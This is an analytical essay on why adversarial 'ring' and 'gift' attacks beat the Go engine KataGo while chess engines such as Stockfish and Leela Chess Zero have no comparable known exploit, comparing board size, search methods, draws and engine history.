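Chess engines once had a known weakness in locked positions, and people exploited it without training an adversarial policy. In these positions, pawns block one another across most of the board, and a player may need dozens of quiet preparatory moves before anything important happens. Engines of the 2000s evaluated positions with handwritten rules and relied on search for the rest. When nothing important could happen within the range of the search, they often moved their pieces back and forth without a plan.

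In November 2003, the former world champion Garry Kasparov beat the engine X3D Fritz in the third game of a four-game match in New York. He locked the centre with an early pawn advance and slowly prepared an attack on one side of the board, while Fritz made a series of aimless moves. The match ended 2–2, so the method did not give Kasparov a general advantage over the engine.

The best-known case came in 2008, when the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the strongest engine available, in an online game with three minutes for each player. Nakamura locked the position and then moved pieces back and forth, which took little thought and so used little of his time. Rybka was ahead in material, so its evaluation still favoured it. As a draw under the fifty-move rule approached, Rybka gave up material to avoid it. That opened the position to Nakamura's advantage, and the game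 lasted 271 moves.

Nakamura's blitz win over Rybka worked more like the Go attack than anything researchers have since done to a chess engine. He used legal moves to reach a type of position that Rybka systematically misjudged, and Rybka then made a losing decision that a club player could have avoided by accepting the draw. The method required no computation. The win does less well on the other two tests. One game does not establish a win rate, especially as nobody publicises the games that such a strategy loses. Nakamura was also one of the best blitz players in the world, so the win does not show that a weak player could have done the same, though much of the game consisted of waiting moves that anyone could play.

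The weakness did not remain a way to win. In August 2014, Nakamura played four games against Stockfish, with help from an older version of Rybka in two and an extra pawn in the other two, and he drew two and won none. Since then, developers have replaced engines' handwritten rules with networks trained on many millions of positions, including locked ones. Stockfish also scales its evaluation down as moves pass without a capture or a pawn move, so its score in a locked position drifts towards a draw instead of staying high until the fiftieth move.

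Engines have had more lasting trouble with fortresses, in which the weaker side sets up a defence that the stronger side cannot break through, whatever its advantage in pieces. Search does not easily recognise a fortress because every line continues without a result and the engine keeps counting the extra pieces. In 2017, the Penrose Institute, founded by the physicist Roger Penrose, publicised a constructed position in which Black had an enormous advantage in pieces but could not make progress against a few locked pawns. Engines rated it as winning for Black, while a human player could see that White could draw by moving the king between safe squares.

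An engine can lose half a point by exchanging into a fortress that it wrongly evaluates as a win, so a weaker player who could reach fortresses regularly would have an exploit. Nobody seems to have shown that a weak player can do this against a current engine. To win, the opponent would also need the engine to avoid the draw and give something up, as Rybka did.

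## Board size and how far tactics reach

The size of the Go board is probably the first explanation that comes to mind for why Go engines have a known exploit and chess engines don't. A game can be larger because it has more possible positions, more legal moves on each turn, or longer chains of facts that a player has to connect. Each of these differences would protect chess in a different way, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

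### Positions, legal moves and game length

A Go position is legal if every group on the board has at least one liberty. Tromp and Farnebäck's *Combinatorics of Go* (2016) gives the exact number of legal positions on the 19×19 board, which is about 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰.

Chess positions are harder to count, because a position is legal only if some sequence of moves leads to it from the start. John Tromp estimated that there are about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ by drawing two million random positions and, with other people's help, finding for each one either a game that reaches it or a proof that no game can (forum post, *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10^44*). The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the commonly used approximation of 10⁴⁷. Both numbers are far smaller than the number for Go.

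On average, a chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn and a Go player about 250. A typical chess game lasts about 80 moves, counting each player's moves separately, and a typical Go game about 150, though games against the ring adversary often run past 200. With *b* legal moves on each of *d* turns, there are *b*ᵈ possible games, or about 10¹²³ in chess and 10³⁶⁰ in Go.

Go's larger number of legal moves could plausibly help an attacker by offering more quiet places for stones that will become important only later, and by spreading the engine's search over more alternatives. The number of possible positions seems less important. KataGo had played about 57 million games, or roughly 10¹⁰ positions, when Wang and colleagues attacked it. That would be a negligible share of all positions in either game, so Go and chess networks both have to judge positions unlike any they have trained on.

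### The argument from distance

A better argument concerns how far apart the facts are that decide a position. It runs as follows:

1. Whether a Go group is safe can depend on a chain of stones that winds across the whole board.
2. After a mistake, the capture can be dozens of moves away.
3. A chess piece can cross the board in a move or two, and most threats in chess take effect within a few moves.
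4. A chess network therefore has fewer long chains of dependence to get wrong, and search exposes its errors sooner.

The rules seem to make chess harder than Go for convolutional networks, even though the known exploits are against Go engines. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), which introduced AlphaZero, says that Go suits these networks because liberties depend only on neighbouring points, whereas a chess queen can cross the board in one move.

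The number of squares or points that a long connection depends on matters more. A rook on one edge of a chessboard attacks a piece on the opposite edge if the six squares between them are empty. In Go, two distant stones belong to the same group only if an unbroken line of stones joins them, and that line can turn corners. In principle, a single group could wind along every other row of a 19×19 board, forming a chain of 199 stones. Real groups are much shorter, but many still have more links than any line on a chessboard.

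Ladders are another example. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps extending it by one stone, so the group zigzags diagonally across the board. The group is captured if it runs into the edge, but one friendly stone in its path can save it, even from the opposite corner. A beginner can trace a ladder with a finger, but ladders are hard for a network to judge without search. Tseng and colleagues describe how KataGo's network receives an input that marks points involved in possible ladders.

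The survey *Playing Games with Algorithms* reports a proof that deciding whether a ladder ends in capture is PSPACE-complete. As boards grow without limit, the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, so a fast general method is unlikely. Chess on boards of unlimited size is at least as hard, so this difficulty does not distinguish Go from chess.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether direct connections between distant points help. They trained two ten-block networks on a million games by strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other had transformer blocks in three of the ten places. On positions from 24 of the ring adversary's games, the mixed network's error in judging the rings was less than half the convolutional network's, and the attack's estimated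 chance of success was 24% rather than 70%. On ladders in human games, the mixed network was 80% accurate, compared with 59% for the convolutional one.

These results support the idea that long chains are difficult for networks, but they don't show that direct connections remove the difficulty. The attack still often succeeded, and the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained also misjudged rings. Both networks learned from human games, so a network can acquire this fault without self-play. Like self-play games, human games seldom contain large rings, which fits the view that missing examples are much of the problem.

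### How soon a mistake shows

The adversary can take more than a hundred moves to prepare a capture, but KataGo can still save the ring during most of that time. Once KataGo has made its last mistake, the capture is much closer. Wang and colleagues sampled 25 of the adversary's wins against KataGo with modest search and 25 against KataGo with ten million visits. In each game, they found the last move at which KataGo could still have won and counted the moves from there to the fastest capture. The average was 6.4 moves in the first set and 8.4 in the second, so the adversary seems to have beaten deeper search partly by setting up captures that were slightly further away.

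Some captures take much longer, as in one of Pelrine's games against the bot JBXKata005, where the ring was lost by move 189 but stayed on the board until about move 237. In six games in the first set, though, only three moves separated the deciding mistake from the capture. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo more search in those six positions. It chose a losing move in all of them at 5,000 visits and in four at 100,000. In one, it still chose the wrong move with a million visits and found the right one only at 2.5 million.

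Three or even eight moves is a short line for a chess engine, and even ten is a very shallow search for Stockfish. The speed with which mistakes are punished in chess therefore can't by itself explain why chess engines seem safe, because punishment also comes quickly in the Go attack. KataGo misses the capture because it spends little of its search checking a ring that its network rates as safe.

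The "gift" attack, in which KataGo throws away two stones, also weakens the argument from distance. It involves no long chain of stones, and the loss follows within a few moves. It still beats KataGo at superhuman settings, but it wins less often as search deepens, unlike the strongest ring attacks. Distance may therefore affect how well a blind spot survives search more than whether a network has one, though a single attack without a ring is weak evidence.

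### Smaller Go boards

If board size alone explained the difference, the attacks should weaken steadily as the board shrinks. KataGo can play on boards of any size up to 19×19, and the adversaries also trained on boards of 7×7 and larger. The table lists Tromp and Farnebäck's counts alongside the smallest boards on which each kind of attack worked.

| Board | Legal positions | Results of trained adversaries |
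|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 8.4 × 10²² | Ordinary wins as Black, no ring or gift attack |
| 8×8 | 9.9 × 10²⁹ | Ordinary wins as Black, no ring or gift attack |
| 9×9 | 1.0 × 10³⁸ | No successful ring or gift attack |
| Chess, 8×8 | 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ | – |
| 10×10 | 9.6 × 10⁴⁶ | No successful ring or gift attack |
| 11×11 | 7.9 × 10⁵⁶ | First wins for the gift attack and for the last adversary of the nine-round series |
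| 12×12 | 5.8 × 10⁶⁷ | First wins for the original ring attack |
| 13×13 | 3.7 × 10⁷⁹ | Transformer still highly vulnerable to its adversary |
| 15×15 | 1.1 × 10¹⁰⁶ | First wins for the adversary that leaves many capturable stones |
| 19×19 | 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ | Wins for all these attacks |

Tseng and colleagues built a ring position by hand on an 11×11 board, which has fewer possible positions than a 19×19 board by a factor of more than 10¹⁰⁰, and their transformer still misjudged it with 512 visits. They use the small boards to answer the objection that a 16-layer transformer is too shallow to follow a long ring. Rings are shorter on small boards, so if depth were the problem, the transformer should have done better there than convolutional networks, but it was still highly vulnerable on 13×13.

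The attacks stop working on Go boards smaller than 11×11, and chess has about as many positions as Go on some of those smaller boards. But the attacks might fail there for several reasons other than the number of positions.

KataGo plays very small boards almost perfectly. Its developer considers 8×8 Go tentatively solved, meaning that KataGo can list most of the best opening lines, although nobody has proved them. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) gives exact results only for boards of up to 30 points, such as 5×6. On 7×7 and 8×8, KataGo wins every game as Black when it plays itself, so an adversary can also win there as Black by playing ordinary good Go. A chessboard has as many squares as an 8×8 Go board has points, but chess has about 500 trillion times as many positions because its pieces are of several types, so a small board doesn't give chess engines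 the same safety.

Wang and colleagues' adversaries also played only 11% of their training games on boards of 11×11 or smaller. Tseng and colleagues say that more training on small boards might have uncovered attacks, though they expect defence to be easier in smaller games. Nobody seems to have trained an adversary mainly on 9×9.

Finally, a ring attack needs room. Even the small trap in the diagram of Black's sixteen-stone ring fills a 7×7 area, and White's outer wall must connect to living groups outside that area. On a 9×9 board, that leaves 32 points for those groups and everything else. This lack of room limits ring attacks, but it is little evidence about whether other weaknesses exist.

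Results on small boards can also depend on the rule about repeated positions. Kharma and Schintke found that Black's best result on a 4×7 board is a win by 12 points if the rules forbid recreating any earlier position. Under a simpler rule against immediate recapture, Black wins all 28 points. They also found a win on a 1×12 board that requires Black to fill one of Black's own eyes. White then captures three stones, and a different set of later positions becomes legal. That win depends on what happened earlier in the game, which a player can't see on the board.

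### Slow facts in chess

Chess can also require looking far ahead. Tromp's *John's Chess Playground* describes a problem by al-Suli that went unsolved for more than a thousand years. Each side has only a king and a ferz, an old piece that moves one square diagonally, and White must capture Black's ferz without losing the white one on the next move. The solution takes 39 single moves, so the deciding capture is much further away than in the typical ring attack. A computer can still solve the problem easily because four pieces have at most about 15 million arrangements, so the length of a solution is a poor measure of how hard it is to find.

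Locked pawns are the nearest chess counterpart to a large Go group. Pawns never move backwards, so a blocked pair can stay in place for the rest of the game. A player may have to check all eight files to know whether either side can ever break through, because a single possible pawn exchange on one edge can change the answer. Engines have often misjudged fortresses, which depend on whether such a breakthrough is possible. The two sides of the board also depend on each other through the king, which may have to guard against a pawn on one side while its own pawns need help on the other.

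Chess does have slow, board-wide facts, but its chains of dependence are usually shorter than in Go because a chessboard has only eight files and at most 32 pieces. Locked positions are also common in human chess games, and chess networks have trained on many of them, whereas large rings of stones are rare in Go.

### Other games

Games that combine size and distance differently could help separate their effects. Grupen's work on AlphaZero-type systems, also reported in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), included two very small games. A search for inconsistent predictions found more than 10,000 positions that the network judged badly in 4×4 tic-tac-toe, which has at most 43 million board arrangements, and more than 50,000 in Connect Four. The average value error on the Connect Four positions was 2.36. The value output runs from −1 to 1, so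 this must be a squared error with a maximum of 4, and the network typically favoured the wrong side. A modified training method cut the error by 45%, to 1.29.

A small board therefore doesn't prevent a network from badly misjudging positions. But the researchers deliberately looked for these positions, and Grupen found that search hides many such errors in play.

Nim shows that a fact that depends on the whole board can be hard to learn even when the rules are simple. The players take turns removing any number of objects from one heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. If the heap sizes are written in binary and every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, the player to move can win. Heaps of 3, 4 and 7 are 011, 100 and 111, so every column has two ones and the player to move loses. If the last heap has 6 objects instead, the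 player to move wins. Changing the size of any one heap turns a losing position into a winning one, so a player can't tell who is winning by looking at only some of the heaps.

In *Impartial Games* (2022), Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style system on Nim and found that it learned less well as the boards grew. They contrast this with chess, where search often makes up for an imperfect network. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024) offers a theoretical explanation based on simple circuits with a fixed number of layers, which would have to be enormous to compute Nim's even-or-odd rule on large inputs. This explanation applies only to a restricted model of neural networks, and within that model a network can avoid the limit if it receives useful information about the game's history or has more steps to compute the answer.

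Nim shows that the number of facts a network has to combine can matter more than how complicated the rules are, though the analogy is loose because a ring's safety isn't an even-or-odd problem. The result of some chess endings similarly depends entirely on whose turn it is, but those endings usually involve few pieces.

Hex complicates the argument from distance. Each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board of hexagonal cells, so every game is decided by a chain across the whole board. If long chains alone made networks exploitable, Hex engines should be easy to exploit, but nobody seems to have published a successful adversarial policy against one. According to *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), the Hex program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and an AlphaZero-type system is competitive with it. Ju and colleagues found that adding transformer blocks raised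 their network's win rate against MoHex on a 19×19 board from 50% to 58%, so a purely convolutional network still has some trouble with long connections. But a Hex network practises judging them in every game it plays. The Go error probably needs both a long chain and a shape that rarely matters in training.

The attack by Lan and colleagues also works in NoGo, a variant of Go in which captures are illegal and a player with no legal move loses. They found adversarial positions for half of the data they tried. As in Go, they made these positions by adding moves rather than through legal play.

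Shogi, or Japanese chess, would probably be the most informative game to attack next. It has a 9×9 board, and players can return captured pieces to play as their own, so it has more legal moves and possible positions than chess. As in chess, rooks and bishops can cross the board in one move, and many threats take effect quickly. There appears to be no published attack like the one on KataGo against a strong shogi or Othello engine. If a weak adversary could regularly beat a superhuman shogi engine, the quick, long-range tactics of chess would look like much weaker protection against such attacks.

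## Alpha-beta search and Monte Carlo tree search

Stockfish uses alpha-beta search and KataGo uses MCTS, and this difference may partly explain why only KataGo has a known exploit of this kind. Alpha-beta search might find the capture of a ring a few moves ahead because it goes through every reply, while MCTS can search the capturing moves too little because its network gives them low probabilities. The difference in search is probably not the full explanation, because Leela Chess Zero also uses MCTS and has no known exploit either.

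### How MCTS can miss a refutation

At each position *x* in its tree, MCTS goes on to the next position *c* with the highest score on the formula that Wang and colleagues give:

*V*(*c*) + *α* · *P*(*c*) · √(*N*(*x*) − 1) / (1 + *N*(*c*)).

The first term is the average value found so far, and the second is a bonus for moves with a high policy probability *P* and few visits *N*. The search uses the formula for both sides' moves.

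An untried move has no average value yet, so KataGo gives it the value of *x* minus 0.2 · √*E*, where *E* is the total policy probability of the moves already tried, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. Once the search has tried the likely moves, *E* is close to 1, and any other move starts about 0.2 below them on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win).

Suppose KataGo has left a ring in danger and the opponent has one move that refutes this. The policy output gives that move a probability of 0.0005, or one in 2,000, and *α* is 1.1. Nearly all visits go to some other move, and its second term shrinks almost to nothing. The refuting move has no visits, so its second term is 1.1 × 0.0005 × √*N*(*x*). The search first tries it when this term makes up the difference of 0.2:

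√*N*(*x*) = 0.2 / (1.1 × 0.0005) ≈ 364, so *N*(*x*) ≈ 132,000.

These are visits to *x*, which gets only a share of the search's total if it is several moves below the position on the board. The number needed also depends on the square of the probability. At 0.005 the search would try the move within 2,000 visits, but at 0.00005 it would need about 13 million.

Trying the move once may not be enough. The search takes the new position's value from the network, and if the network still rates the ring as safe, the refuting move looks no better than the others. Moves of equal value then get visits in proportion to their policy probabilities, so this one gets about one visit in 2,000. If the capture also needs a second move with a probability of 0.0005, the search has to make 132,000 visits below the first move before it tries the second, which takes about 264 million visits to *x*. This calculation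 simplifies a real search, but it shows how a very large search can miss a capture only a few moves away.

MCTS is also slow to revise its estimate of a move, because *V* is an average. If a move has averaged 0.9 over 100,000 visits, it takes about 5,600 visits returning −1 to lower the average to 0.8. The engine also usually plays the move with the most visits, so an alternative usually has to catch up in visits first. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012) studied this in an early form of MCTS that had no network. On artificial game trees with a planted winning strategy, search time grew exponentially with the depth of the critical moves, and averaging made early mistakes slow to correct.

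### What alpha-beta search guarantees

Alpha-beta search follows each move to a set depth, measured in plies (moves by one player), before it goes on to the next. Suppose the first move it examines for White leads to an even position against best play. If it then finds a reply to the second move that wins a knight for Black, the second move is already worse than the first, so the search can skip Black's other replies to it. The result is the same as if it had examined every line to that depth.

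How much alpha-beta search can skip depends on the order in which it tries moves. It skips the most when it always tries the best move first. To show that White can get at least a certain result, it then needs one move at each of White's turns and all of Black's replies. Over six plies with 35 moves a turn, this gives 35³ = 42,875 final positions. Showing that Black can hold White to that result takes one move at each of Black's turns and all of White's moves, which gives another 42,875. The two sets share one position, so the smallest tree that settles six plies has 85,749 final positions, compared with 1.8 billion for a search that skips nothing. For *b* moves a turn and an even number of plies *d*, the smallest tree has 2*b*^(*d*/2) − 1 final positions.

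| Depth in plies | Chess, 35 moves a turn | Go, 250 moves a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 499 |
| 4 | 2,449 | 124,999 |
| 6 | 85,749 | about 31 million |
| 8 | about 3 million | about 7.8 billion |

Stockfish searches 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware, and at that speed six plies of chess take less than a thousandth of a second. KataGo's network is far slower. Ten million visits take more than an hour a move even on high-end consumer hardware, according to Wang and colleagues. At that speed, six plies of Go would take over three hours and eight plies more than a month. Ring captures are typically six to eight moves away, so an alpha-beta search using KataGo's network would be too slow to catch most of them in a normal game.

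Go programmers have had little success with fast evaluations. As *Learning to Play* explains, the early programs estimated territory by calculations spreading out from the stones and checked which groups were alive. This was much slower than scoring each piece by its square from a table, as chess programs did, so Go programs had to be highly selective about which moves they searched. MCTS suited Go because it needs no such evaluation. The first versions played random moves from each position to the end of the game. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) adds that MCTS can concentrate on promising lines, whereas the ordinary method searches all lines to the same depth and needs exponentially more computation as that depth increases.

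Even in chess, alpha-beta's guarantee covers only what happens within the search depth. If a piece is captured on the seventh ply, a six-ply search can detect the threat only through its evaluation function.

Stockfish also gives up part of the guarantee so that it can search deeper, for example through null-move pruning. When the side to move seems to be well ahead, the search lets it skip its turn and examines the opponent's replies to a reduced depth. If that side is still well ahead, the search abandons the position, because a real move should be at least as good as no move. This assumption is false in zugzwang, so engines restrict the shortcut in endgames with few pieces. The shortcut can also miss slow threats, such as one that needs eight plies when 12 remain but the reduced search covers only five. KataGo makes a similar mistake when it plays elsewhere while the opponent closes in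 on a ring, because a move elsewhere helps the ring no more than skipping a turn would.

Late-move reductions are another shortcut. The search ranks the moves in a position, searches the first few to full depth and the rest to a smaller depth, and searches a later move again at full depth only if it does better than expected. This works well because late moves are usually bad. But a quiet move whose benefit appears only at the end of a long line tends to rank late, and the reduced search then stops before reaching the benefit. The reductions also add up, so if a refutation contains three quiet moves and each is reduced by three plies, a search with a nominal depth of 20 looks only 11 plies along that line.

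The mirrored-board tests show that these shortcuts matter in practice. Pure alpha-beta search gives the same result whatever order it tries the moves in, but Martin and colleagues found that Stockfish's score for a position could depend on the order. That can happen only because of reductions and similar shortcuts, such as reusing results from searches of different depths. Stockfish's result at a given depth is therefore not guaranteed to match a full search to that depth. But each increase in nominal depth also deepens the reduced lines, so the shortcuts usually delay Stockfish in finding a refutation rather than prevent it from finding one.

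### How much search helped KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested the adversary against the same KataGo network with very different amounts of search. The last column gives the Elo lead an ordinary player would need to win as often as the adversary did.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | Equivalent Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | about 620 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | about 260 |
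| 10 million | 50 | 72% | about 160 |

The last two rows cover 50 games each, so chance could explain the difference between them, but not the fall from 97.3%. Search therefore helped, though much less than against ordinary opponents. Wang and colleagues estimate that an older KataGo network gains about 830 Elo points when its visits increase 50-fold, from 1,600 to 80,000. Against the adversary, a 2,400-fold increase recovered only about 460 points. The test with ten million visits slightly understates the benefit of that much search, because KataGo ran 1,024 search threads in parallel to finish the games in a reasonable time, and more threads make it weaker at the same number of visits.

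However, the win rates may overstate how much extra search improved KataGo's judgment of the positions, because the adversary predicts KataGo's replies less accurately as KataGo searches more. In a separate test, an earlier version of the adversary won every game when it simulated KataGo's search exactly, but lost some when it did not. KataGo might also form fewer rings when it searches more, without judging them any better.

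To rule out such effects, the team's Go expert chose ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits a move and in which the right and wrong moves were clear. In each game, the expert found the last position in which KataGo could still have won. The researchers then gave KataGo more visits in these positions. They did the same for six positions in which the deciding mistake came only three moves before the capture.

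| KataGo's visits | Right move in the ten positions | Right move in the six short traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

More search clearly improved KataGo's judgement, but KataGo needed hundreds of thousands of visits to solve problems that a club player could solve by counting liberties. A three-move trap was no easier than the others, which fits the calculation above. The number of moves matters less than how little probability the policy output assigns to them.

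The adversary also set deeper traps for opponents that searched more. The capture came on average 8.4 moves after the mistake against ten million visits and 6.4 moves after it against modest search, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.014). No capture against ten million visits came in fewer than five moves. Selection may explain part of the difference, since a deep search would have escaped the short traps and those games would not appear among the adversary's wins. But the expert also found the positions from games against deeper searches more complex, so the adversary probably learned in training to hide the capture better.

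Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits a move and gave it a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five. They estimate that this is about a hundred times as many visits as engines use in tournaments against each other.

Tseng and colleagues call an engine inference-compute robust if extra computation per move overcomes its weaknesses efficiently. By this standard, KataGo did better against the "gift" attack, which fades as its search deepens, than against most of the ring attacks. When they trained a new adversary against the network they had hardened in nine rounds, exploiting it at 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times the computation needed at 256 visits. Most of the increase came from the victim's own search during the training games. Up to 1,024 visits, the computation needed for the attack therefore grew roughly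 in proportion to the defender's search. At 4,096 visits, however, further training stopped helping the adversary.

### Leela Chess Zero as the control case

Alpha-beta search protects a chess engine only against refutations that the search can reach. Rybka used it in 2008 and still lost to Nakamura in a locked position. The fifty-move rule can take a hundred plies to end a game, far more than Rybka could search, so it had to rely on its evaluation, which was wrong.

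Alpha-beta search could explain at most why no comparable exploit of Stockfish is known. Nobody has published one against Leela Chess Zero either, and something else would have to explain that, because Leela chooses which positions to search with nearly the same formula as KataGo. If KataGo lost because MCTS is exploitable, Leela should be exploitable too. The lack of a published exploit does not prove that Leela is robust, since nobody seems to have tried a comparable attack on it.

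A full comparison would also need a strong Go engine that uses alpha-beta search, and none exists. If the ring attack failed against such an engine, the search method would look much more important.

Early work on MCTS makes the lack of a known exploit in chess more surprising. Ramanujan and colleagues replaced the random playouts in their search with the evaluation from GNU Chess, an older alpha-beta program. Even with 50,000 iterations, the program was only about as strong as a two-ply search with the same evaluation. They blamed traps, which are moves that allow the opponent a short, forced sequence that wins or gains a large advantage. In 26 of 50 grandmaster games, they found at least one position where a two-ply and an eight-ply search disagreed significantly about the value of the best move. When neither program had any chess knowledge beyond recognising the end of a game, MCTS beat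 ordinary search with scores of 74% to 96%. Traps hurt MCTS mainly when the opponent's evaluation could recognise the gains.

Short traps are the known weakness of MCTS, and chess is full of them. Based on search method alone, one would expect the exploits to be in chess rather than Go. Leela probably avoids the traps because they appeared in a large share of its network's training games, whereas dangerous rings hardly ever appeared in KataGo's.

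Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, measured how well Leela's search corrects its network. They collected 8,648 chess puzzles with a single clearly winning move. In each, a middle layer of the network ranked the winning move first, but the final policy output ranked another move higher. In 87% of the puzzles the solution gave up material, while the network usually preferred a quiet, safe move. They then ran Leela with its default settings and different search limits.

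| Leela's visits | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning move chosen | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |

Leela needed a few hundred visits to correct nearly all these errors, while KataGo needed hundreds of thousands for the ring positions. Two features of the puzzles explain much of this difference. The policy output ranked the winning move too low but still gave it a median probability of 0.16, compared with 0.0005 in the illustration above. In 97% of the puzzles, the value output also rated the position after the winning move above the position after the network's top-ranked move, so a few visits to the winning move were enough for the search to find that it was better. In the ring positions, both outputs are wrong until just before the capture.

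Leela's policy and value outputs were both wrong in a few chess puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues ran the deeper search that Leela uses to generate training games, with a median of 861 visits, and it still preferred a wrong move in 49 of the 8,648 puzzles. In most of these 49, the value output rated the position after the winning move as lost, so the search gave that move few visits. These puzzles resemble the ring in Go more than the others do, though nobody has shown that an opponent could steer Leela into such positions.

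The sample probably makes Leela look stronger than it is. It includes only puzzles where the network found the rest of the solution once it had the first move, which excludes positions it could not handle at all. The puzzles also came from human games, while an attacker would steer the game toward the positions Leela handles worst.

Leela's settings also make its search broader than the one in the illustration. Its exploration constant starts at 1.745 and rises with the number of visits. An untried move's estimated value starts up to 0.33 below its parent's instead of 0.2, which on its own would narrow the search. But Leela also flattens its policy output by raising every probability to the power 1/1.359 and rescaling, so a move with a probability of 0.0005 counts as about 0.003. With these settings, Leela would first try that move after roughly 3,000 visits instead of 132,000. KataGo has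 changed its settings since 2019, so this is not a measured difference between the current engines, but it shows that two engines with the same method can neglect very different moves.

An attacker could test how much Leela's search matters by playing the same adversary against the same network with and without tree search. According to the LeelaChessZero release notes, users have been able to switch between search algorithms since version 0.32. The default is Leela's usual MCTS, and other modes play directly from the policy or the value output.

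### Cheap evaluation, few moves and forcing refutations

If the search method is not the cause by itself, three related differences could still help chess engines.

The first is fast evaluation, which lets Stockfish examine far more positions than an engine with a large network. When Fluri and colleagues matched the two engines for strength, Stockfish had to search about 200 positions for each of Leela's visits. In January 2026, Jouni complained in the chess programming forum thread *LC0 at position 10-11 in current TCEC and CCC tournaments* that Leela needed eight graphics cards worth about €20,000 to perform as well as Stockfish did on a €500 processor. After 52 games in the semi-final of an engine championship, Stockfish had 30 points and Leela 23, with four other engines between them.

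Fast evaluations have their own errors. Until version 19, Stockfish used a second, even smaller network for some positions. The developers report that removing it made the engine stronger in positions where the small network had underperformed. Stockfish can also correct its evaluation during a game. It records how far its searches have disagreed with the network's evaluations of positions with similar features, such as the same pawn structure, and adjusts later evaluations accordingly. This could make a systematic misjudgement harder to exploit if the search finds some of the errors. It would do little about a position like the ring, where search and evaluation agree until it is almost too late. Fast evaluation cannot explain why Leela has no known exploit, because Leela's network is large and slow.

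Chess has fewer legal moves per turn than Go, which helps both kinds of chess engine. In alpha-beta search, this accounts for the difference between 86,000 positions in chess and 31 million in Go at six plies. In MCTS, the policy output divides its probability among fewer moves. If a network gives a refuting move a tenth of the average probability, that is about 0.003 in chess and 0.0004 in Go. The number of visits needed before the search first tries the move is inversely proportional to the square of this probability, so the Go engine needs about 50 times as many, roughly 200,000 instead of 4,000. Each further move like this in the refutation multiplies the difference by about another seven. The advantage holds only for moves that the networks underrate to the same degree in both games, and a chess network that gave a good move a probability of 0.00001 would lose the advantage.

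Chess refutations tend to be forcing, which probably matters more than their length. They are often short, but a ring in Go can also be captured within three moves of the deciding mistake. In the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected, 77% of the winning moves were checks and 78% were captures, and many were both. A check leaves the opponent few replies, so the search can follow the line with little computation. A capture changes the number of pieces on the board, which any evaluation can detect. Stockfish also puts captures that gain material near the front of its move ordering and reduces their search depth less than that of quiet moves.

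An attacker captures a ring mostly with quiet moves, filling one liberty after another, and the evaluation hardly changes until the last one or two. Chess has similar sequences in locked positions and fortresses. These are a small part of the game, but both search methods are weakest there. Alpha-beta search examines quiet moves to a reduced depth, and MCTS gives them few visits unless the policy output favours them. The engine then depends on its network's evaluation of the position, as KataGo did with the rings.

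## Draws and endgame tablebases

A chess engine that misjudges a locked position may still draw, which isn't possible in Go with a half-point komi. Chess engines can also use endgame tablebases, which store the correct result of every position with few enough pieces. Draws and tablebases could each make a chess engine's blind spots harder to exploit.

### What a mistake costs

Let *r* be an engine's result from a position if both sides play perfectly, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In Go, *r* is always 1 or −1, so a move that lowers it loses the game unless the opponent errs in return. In chess, a move can lower *r* from 1 to 0, which loses half a point, and the engine loses the game only if *r* reaches −1. A poor move that leaves a drawn position drawn does not change *r*. Chess players use the term "drawing margin" for how much worse off a player can be and still draw.

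For top engines, the margin between a draw and a win is roughly the value of a pawn. According to *Useful data*, a page of Stockfish's documentation, the engine scales its scores so that a lead of 1.00 gives it a 50% chance of beating itself in games of one minute a side plus 0.6 seconds a move.

### How often top players draw

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) had AlphaZero play itself under the ordinary rules of chess and nine variants. In ordinary chess, White scored 54.1% in games from the end of training, 51.8% with one second per move and 50.8% with one minute per move. The share of draws rose with thinking time under every set of rules, which suggests that the starting position is a draw.

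Top correspondence players, who have days for each move and may consult engines, now almost never beat one another. Tani (2026) reports in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that players in the 34th world championship final, which began in December 2024, had finished 54% of their games by August 2026, and that all of those games were draws.

Engines playing themselves draw nearly as often when they choose their own openings. In November 2025, Jouni Uski reported two matches between Stockfish 17.1 and a newer development version in *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*. In a reply to Jouni's *HERT book is drawish*, another forum member reported running Stockfish 16.1 against itself from a prepared set of openings.

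Organisers of engine tournaments reduce the number of draws by choosing unbalanced openings. The African Chess Confederation, reporting on a championship final, explains that top engines had become so strong that only heavily biased openings could separate them. The engines take turns playing the better side. A 2019 final still had 81 draws in 100 games, while Chessdom lists 36 draws in the 2026 final. Stockfish's developers use similar openings for their tests. Uski (2025), in *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*, quotes a match in which one side started with a lead of about a pawn.

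| Players | Openings | Games | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence world championship final, to August 2026 | Players' choice | 54% of the schedule | 100% |
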